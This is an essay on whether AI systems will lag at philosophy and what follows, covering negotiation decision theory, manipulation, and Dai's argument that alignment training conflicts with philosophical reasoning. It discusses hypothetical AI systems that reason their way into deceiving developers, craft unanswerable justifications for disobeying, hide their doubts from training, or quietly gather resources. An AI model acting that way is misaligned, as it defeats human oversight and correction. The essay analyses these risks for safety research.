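Accepting earns $20 billion and refusing earns nothing, so a system that considers only the effects of its choice should accept. But the other side may have made this demand because it predicted that the system would give in. If the system were known to refuse such demands, opponents who could predict its behaviour might offer an even split instead. The rest would make the demand anyway, and both sides would get nothing. If a share p of opponents can predict the system's behaviour, a policy of refusing earns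 $50 billion × p on average, which is more than $20 billion when p is above 40%.

The system can do this arithmetic instantly, but it still has to decide whether to evaluate its policy or its current choice. This is the dispute behind Newcomb's problem. Carlsmith thinks AI systems with the wrong approach to decision theory could plausibly cause catastrophes in conflicts and negotiations.

A system could try to avoid such mistakes by modifying itself, for example by making a binding commitment to do whatever a wiser version of itself would have wanted, but it would have to define "wiser". If it defined "wiser" as "better at assigning probabilities" and later concluded that probabilities were the wrong way to handle some kinds of uncertainty, the commitment would still bind it to that method.

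One writer illustrates the problem with an imagined conversation between two copies of an aligned system about whether to cooperate with distant minds they can never contact. One copy puts the probability that those minds make decisions the way it does at 0.213, and defends the figure by saying that its principles have produced accurate forecasts in the past. The other asks why that is a reason to trust them here. They decide to consult an idealised version of their developers' old views, but then realise they don't know what "idealised" means.

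Decisions about AI welfare may also be urgent. Suppose the government asks its system to offer citizens a longer life by scanning their brains and running the scans on computers. If the scans are not conscious, everyone who gives up their body to be scanned dies, and a scan's report that all is well doesn't prove otherwise. If the scans are conscious and officials treat them as software, the government may delete people to save electricity. *AI for AI for epistemics*, an essay on AI tools for better reasoning, warns that people might make both errors on a larger scale, by handing the universe to digital minds that are not conscious or by failing to give digital minds the moral seriousness they deserve.

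### Mistakes that people can correct

Carlsmith agrees that a good future probably depends on answering such questions well. But he says this doesn't require answering them now, or even knowing now what procedure will answer them. He argues that people have never known the whole path ahead and need only take the next few steps well.

He also points out that people often get philosophical questions wrong and society still functions. For example, someone misjudges whether a remark was dishonest, or a country passes an unjust law. Such mistakes can be very harmful, but they are existential only if they put people permanently on the wrong path. Borderline cases may also matter less than they seem to. Someone who values life may be unable to say whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive, but the pattern lacks most of what made them value life.

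People don't need a theory of ethics to classify the most dangerous things an AI system could do, such as killing everyone, copying itself onto other computers without permission or lying about its motives. Carlsmith allows that bad philosophy could still lead a system to do these things. A system committed to honesty might think for a long time, decide that other values outweigh honesty, and begin to deceive people. Its developers would know the deception was wrong if they discovered it, but the system's own reasoning would have failed to prevent it.

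The AI's concepts don't have to be perfect, either. A system built to make as many paperclips as possible would look for the object that met its definition of a paperclip and took the fewest resources to make, so a small error in the definition could ruin the result. A system that stays honest while doing other work has much less reason to look for borderline cases of honesty.

If an AI system is unsure about a philosophical question, it can often ask people. For the brain scans, asking would be far better than guessing, since officials could delay the programme while philosophers and neuroscientists debated the question. The negotiating system has only a minute, but its government could have told it in advance how to respond to such demands.

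However, people can only answer questions they understand. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who do what ants would want, as the ants themselves understand it. They might build bridges and defend the nest, but they would never investigate the world scientifically, because the ants would have no concept of science. A superintelligent system that consulted people about everything might be limited in the same way.

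### Manipulation

Carlsmith's main exception is manipulation. He thinks people would, on reflection, care a lot about the difference between being manipulated and being persuaded fairly. If AI systems systematically manipulated humanity, he would consider it an existential catastrophe.

Some cases, such as brainwashing, are clear, but others are not. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking could quote the death rate, show a photograph of a diseased lung, or mention the patient's young daughter. All three are truthful and may work. People disagree about which, if any, goes too far, and have no settled theory to appeal to.

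The doctor also has only a rough idea of how the patient will react. A highly capable AI system might know that the photograph had a 30% chance of working and the mention of the daughter an 80% chance, and it might know the odds for a thousand other sentences it could choose. Parents have some of this power over children and advertisers have a little over customers, but Carlsmith expects advanced AI systems to have far more over everyone. Whatever such a system says, it will be choosing its effect on the listener to a degree that no human speaker ever has, and existing customs about fair persuasion were not made for speakers with that much control.

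An AI system may not be able to settle what counts as manipulation by asking people. The case may be too complicated to explain, as when the system interacts with someone through a million bots at once. There may be no time to ask, or the way the system asks may determine the answer.

This last difficulty does not depend on superintelligence. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, describing outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved changed which option most philosophers chose. A system that knew this could get a majority for either option by choosing the wording. To choose a neutral wording, it would first have to know which wording was neutral. It could show people both versions, but the order might influence them. The system therefore needs a good understanding of manipulation before it can ask the question fairly.

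Carlsmith would postpone many other philosophical problems, such as what rules should govern settling space. Developers could first build systems that don't go rogue and that help with work that doesn't require very human-like judgement, then use those systems to build AIs that are better at philosophy. Manipulation has to be addressed earlier, because the systems helping with this research would already be advising the researchers and able to manipulate them. He thinks AI honesty may raise similar problems.

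One reader found this alarming for a different reason, saying that a world in which the problem in the example actually arises is already "absurdly dangerous". If so, the example may be a better argument for not building such systems yet than for teaching them philosophy. Using weaker systems would also reduce the problem. A developer could forbid a system to predict how a particular person will respond to different phrasings, but a system that couldn't predict people's reactions at all would be bad at explaining anything.

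### Whether people would notice

A reader of Dai's post about hands objected that people would easily notice if AI systems were bad at philosophy, and would not voluntarily hand power to systems they knew were incompetent, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The reader acknowledged that this could fail if people were unable to tell good philosophy from philosophy that only looked good, but argued that the same is true of economic policies and saw no reason to single out philosophy.

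Dai answered that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy. He has also said that today's systems are so poor at philosophy that almost nobody trusts them with it, which protects people for now. If the systems seemed to improve more than they had, many more people would trust them, and it could be hard to persuade them not to.

A made-up example shows how a real improvement could have this effect. Suppose an AI system gives wrong answers to 30 of 100 philosophical questions, and people notice 15 of the mistakes. Its developers train it on people's corrections, after which it makes only 1 mistake that people notice but still makes 12 that they don't. The actual error rate has fallen from 30% to 13%, while the error rate people can see has fallen from 15% to 1%. Someone willing to rely on a system that is wrong at most 5% of the time would rightly have refused to use the old one,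 but would now accept one that is wrong 13% of the time.

The mathematician comparison is strongest for mistakes that people notice, such as misstating a theory, and weakest for a system that claims to be better at philosophy than any human. In another episode of its podcast, Forethought discussed whether people could tell if such a claim was true. It also raised the opposite danger, that developers might reject systems whose moral conclusions seem weird and so lock in something mediocre. A developer in 1700 who did this might well have rejected a system for condemning slavery.

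People may also hand over power to AI without deciding to. If AI speeds up technological progress, urgent philosophical questions will arise faster than people can study them, and Dai expects many people to be tempted to let AI systems settle them. He thinks it would probably be too late to stop by the time anyone recognised the problem. He later noted one narrow exception, in which the AI systems realise that they are bad at philosophy, understand the danger and tell people to pause. He expects systems to lack this strategic insight too, though it may be somewhat easier to train.

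### Whether to train AI in philosophy at all

If a lag is dangerous, the obvious remedy is to train AI systems to be better at philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog supports this partly because the alternative is to leave decisions to people, who seem very unlikely to act in the morally best way. Even a system that was only as good as an extremely sharp human philosopher at stating claims precisely and finding objections could decide more carefully than most politicians. It would probably still miss most of the value the future could have, because such systems, like human philosophers, would be far from agreeing on the hardest questions. Bentham's Bulldog also expects progress to be quick, since philosophers, unlike biologists, rarely have to wait for experiments.

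The comparison with politicians assumes that the system is morally motivated and that whoever controls it lets it act on its conclusions. A ruler could instead use a system that excels at philosophy to write strong justifications for decisions already made.

The writer who proposed using AI for philosophy proofs was more cautious about training AI to do philosophy. Because it is hard to tell whether a philosophical position is correct, the writer feared that such training would make AI systems better at persuading people of incorrect ones. It might also make misalignment harder to detect. If a current system tries to justify disobeying an instruction, its argument may be clumsy enough to reveal the misalignment, but after years of practice at philosophy it might produce a justification that its developers couldn't fault. The writer had no strong view on how much these risks mattered.

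AI would still pose a danger of persuasion without training in philosophy, because human-feedback training on ordinary conversation already rewards answers that people find convincing. The added danger from philosophical training probably depends on what that training rewards. Rewarding a model for finding flaws in bad arguments should make it more useful to people who want to resist persuasion, but it would become less useful to them if it were rewarded for winning readers over.

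An AI that is better at philosophy might also reason its way to rejecting its own values. Dale and Saad discuss arguments that could have this effect in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. They typically start from the claim that evolution gave people their moral beliefs because those beliefs helped them survive and reproduce, not because they were true, and conclude that people have little reason to trust those beliefs. An AI that had learned its values from people might accept such an argument and revise those values drastically. Dale and Saad propose using these arguments as test cases, since an approach to alignment that can't handle them is incomplete. A developer could present them to a model before release and check whether its behaviour changes, though passing would not show that the model could withstand arguments nobody has thought of.

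One philosopher who works full-time on AI safety suggests a compromise. Developers would build assistants that accept correction and have no philosophical views they want to act on. People could ask these assistants for every position on a question, the most serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers spend whole careers working out one small part of this, and they make mistakes others have to find. The philosopher thinks good assistants would be a huge help, and so doesn't expect philosophical difficulty to make alignment much harder.

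Dai replied that the map of arguments grows exponentially. If every argument has three serious replies, the tenth round alone contains 59,049 (3^10) arguments. Somebody has to choose which ones to pursue, and a system with poor philosophical judgement may choose badly. Even a complete map would not be enough, because philosophers who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions. Dai fears that people would either get the answers wrong despite the help or give up and let the assistants decide.

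The assistants would still help eliminate positions with fatal objections and show a government that its experts disagree before it does something permanent. Dai has since suggested that philosophers could start by explaining these problems clearly enough that AI researchers, politicians and the public see that they exist, which is a smaller task than solving them. The philosopher agreed that this would be valuable, mainly because it would make people more likely to use future AI systems to work on the problems.

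### A conflict between alignment and philosophy

For years, Dai's main hope apart from a pause was that people would build AI systems that were both aligned with humans and very good at philosophy. In December 2025 he published an argument that these two aims conflict. It goes roughly as follows.

1. A good alignment researcher, human or AI, needs a correct understanding of the nature of values.
2. Nobody has solved metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about, so the correct attitude to it at present is uncertainty.
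3. On several plausible views in metaethics, an AI system should not always do what humans want.
4. A system that takes those views seriously therefore can't be certain that it should be aligned with humans.
5. Alignment training pushes a system toward that certainty, so it may suppress or distort the system's philosophical reasoning.

The first step is open to doubt. An engineer doesn't need a theory of value to train a model to follow instructions, just as someone doesn't need one to teach a child to keep promises. But the engineer does need some view of values to decide whose instructions the model should follow when people disagree, and whether following instructions is good enough. The second step is easier to accept, because philosophers disagree so much about moral realism.

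Dai supports the third step with two examples. If moral realism is true, a system should presumably do what is objectively right even when humans want something else. If instead an agent's real values are whatever it would endorse after ideal reflection, the system's reflection might lead it to different values than human reflection would. A numerical example shows how the fourth step follows. If a system thinks there is a 20% chance that objective moral truths exist, and a 50% chance that, if they do, they forbid what its user has asked for, it should think there is a 10% chance that obeying is objectively wrong.

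Dai thinks a wise human this uncertain would gather generally useful resources, avoid possible moral disasters and wait for moral philosophy to be solved. A wise AI system would seemingly do the same on its own behalf, but an AI system quietly gathering resources is one of the things alignment researchers most want to prevent.

Training might end this conflict in several ways. The system could become a firm anti-realist, since that view leaves it with the least reason to doubt its obedience. It could say it was uncertain about metaethics but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. Or it could keep its doubts and learn to hide them, which would be the worst outcome for safety. This assumes that a system's philosophical beliefs can affect its behaviour, and Dai thinks they can in current designs.

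One commenter suspected that the argument depends on treating an AI system as a single natural agent, like a person. Developers could instead build some systems to do philosophical research without any sense of acting for themselves, others to plan on behalf of human institutions, and others to follow instructions as simple tools. The commenter wasn't sure whether the conflict would reappear in this arrangement. It might, because the planning systems would have to use the research, and its findings might imply that they should stop obeying. Another commenter asked whether alignment training really pushes systems toward certainty, and expected an aligned system to acknowledge unavoidable moral uncertainty.

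That doubt seems justified. A nurse may be unsure whether a hospital rule is right and still follow it, because she knows she could be mistaken and that hospitals work badly when everyone follows their own judgement. Developers could train a system to obey for similar reasons, without requiring it to be certain that obedience is right. Dai anticipates part of this reply: he thinks humans are rather poor at philosophy, so a system that was better at it would find their corrections hard to accept. But a system that lags at philosophy, and knows it, has a good reason to accept correction, so the conflict is greatest for a system that has overcome the lag.

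Researchers could test for this distortion by asking a model whether a robot built by Martians should obey the Martians if morality is objective, then asking the same question about the model and its own developers. If Dai is right, alignment training should widen the difference between the two answers. Dhoot and colleagues shifted models' views on decision theory by training them against taking financial risks, but nobody has shown that the shift was a distortion.

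### Three probabilities

A few people have put numbers on parts of this dispute. The exact propositions matter because they are easy to confuse.

| Source | Probability | Proposition |
|---|---|---|
| A commenter on an online forum | 30–40% | A superintelligent system will be philosophically competent without its developers making a special effort, provided they have succeeded in making it try to do what people want |
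| Bentham's Bulldog | About 60% | The world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions |
| Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, as the same commenter reported | 27% | Someone will have solved AI philosophical competence five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence |

The commenter counted a system as philosophically competent if it would not cause an existential catastrophe through philosophical incompetence. A cautious system that knew no answers to moral questions but always kept people's options open could meet this standard and still fail Bentham's Bulldog's. A system that could discover the answers might be possible in principle but go unfunded or arrive too late.

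The 60% and 30–40% figures are estimates of different things, so one person could hold both. The commenter's estimate assumes that developers succeed at alignment, which may not happen, and concerns what they would get without trying. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate covers anything the world could ever build and sets no date. The Metaculus question has a deadline but doesn't require developers to succeed at alignment first. The commenter advised taking the Metaculus forecast with "a lump of salt" because the question is so unlike most others on the site.

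The 30–40% figure is also old. The commenter based it mainly on Dai's writings, and partly on the results of OpenAI's 2024 model o1, which had improved much more at calculus and chemistry than at writing. Later models have had far more training, and the commenter might now give a different number. None of the three figures estimates how far AI systems will lag at philosophy, or how likely a lag is to cause a catastrophe if developers work hard to prevent one.
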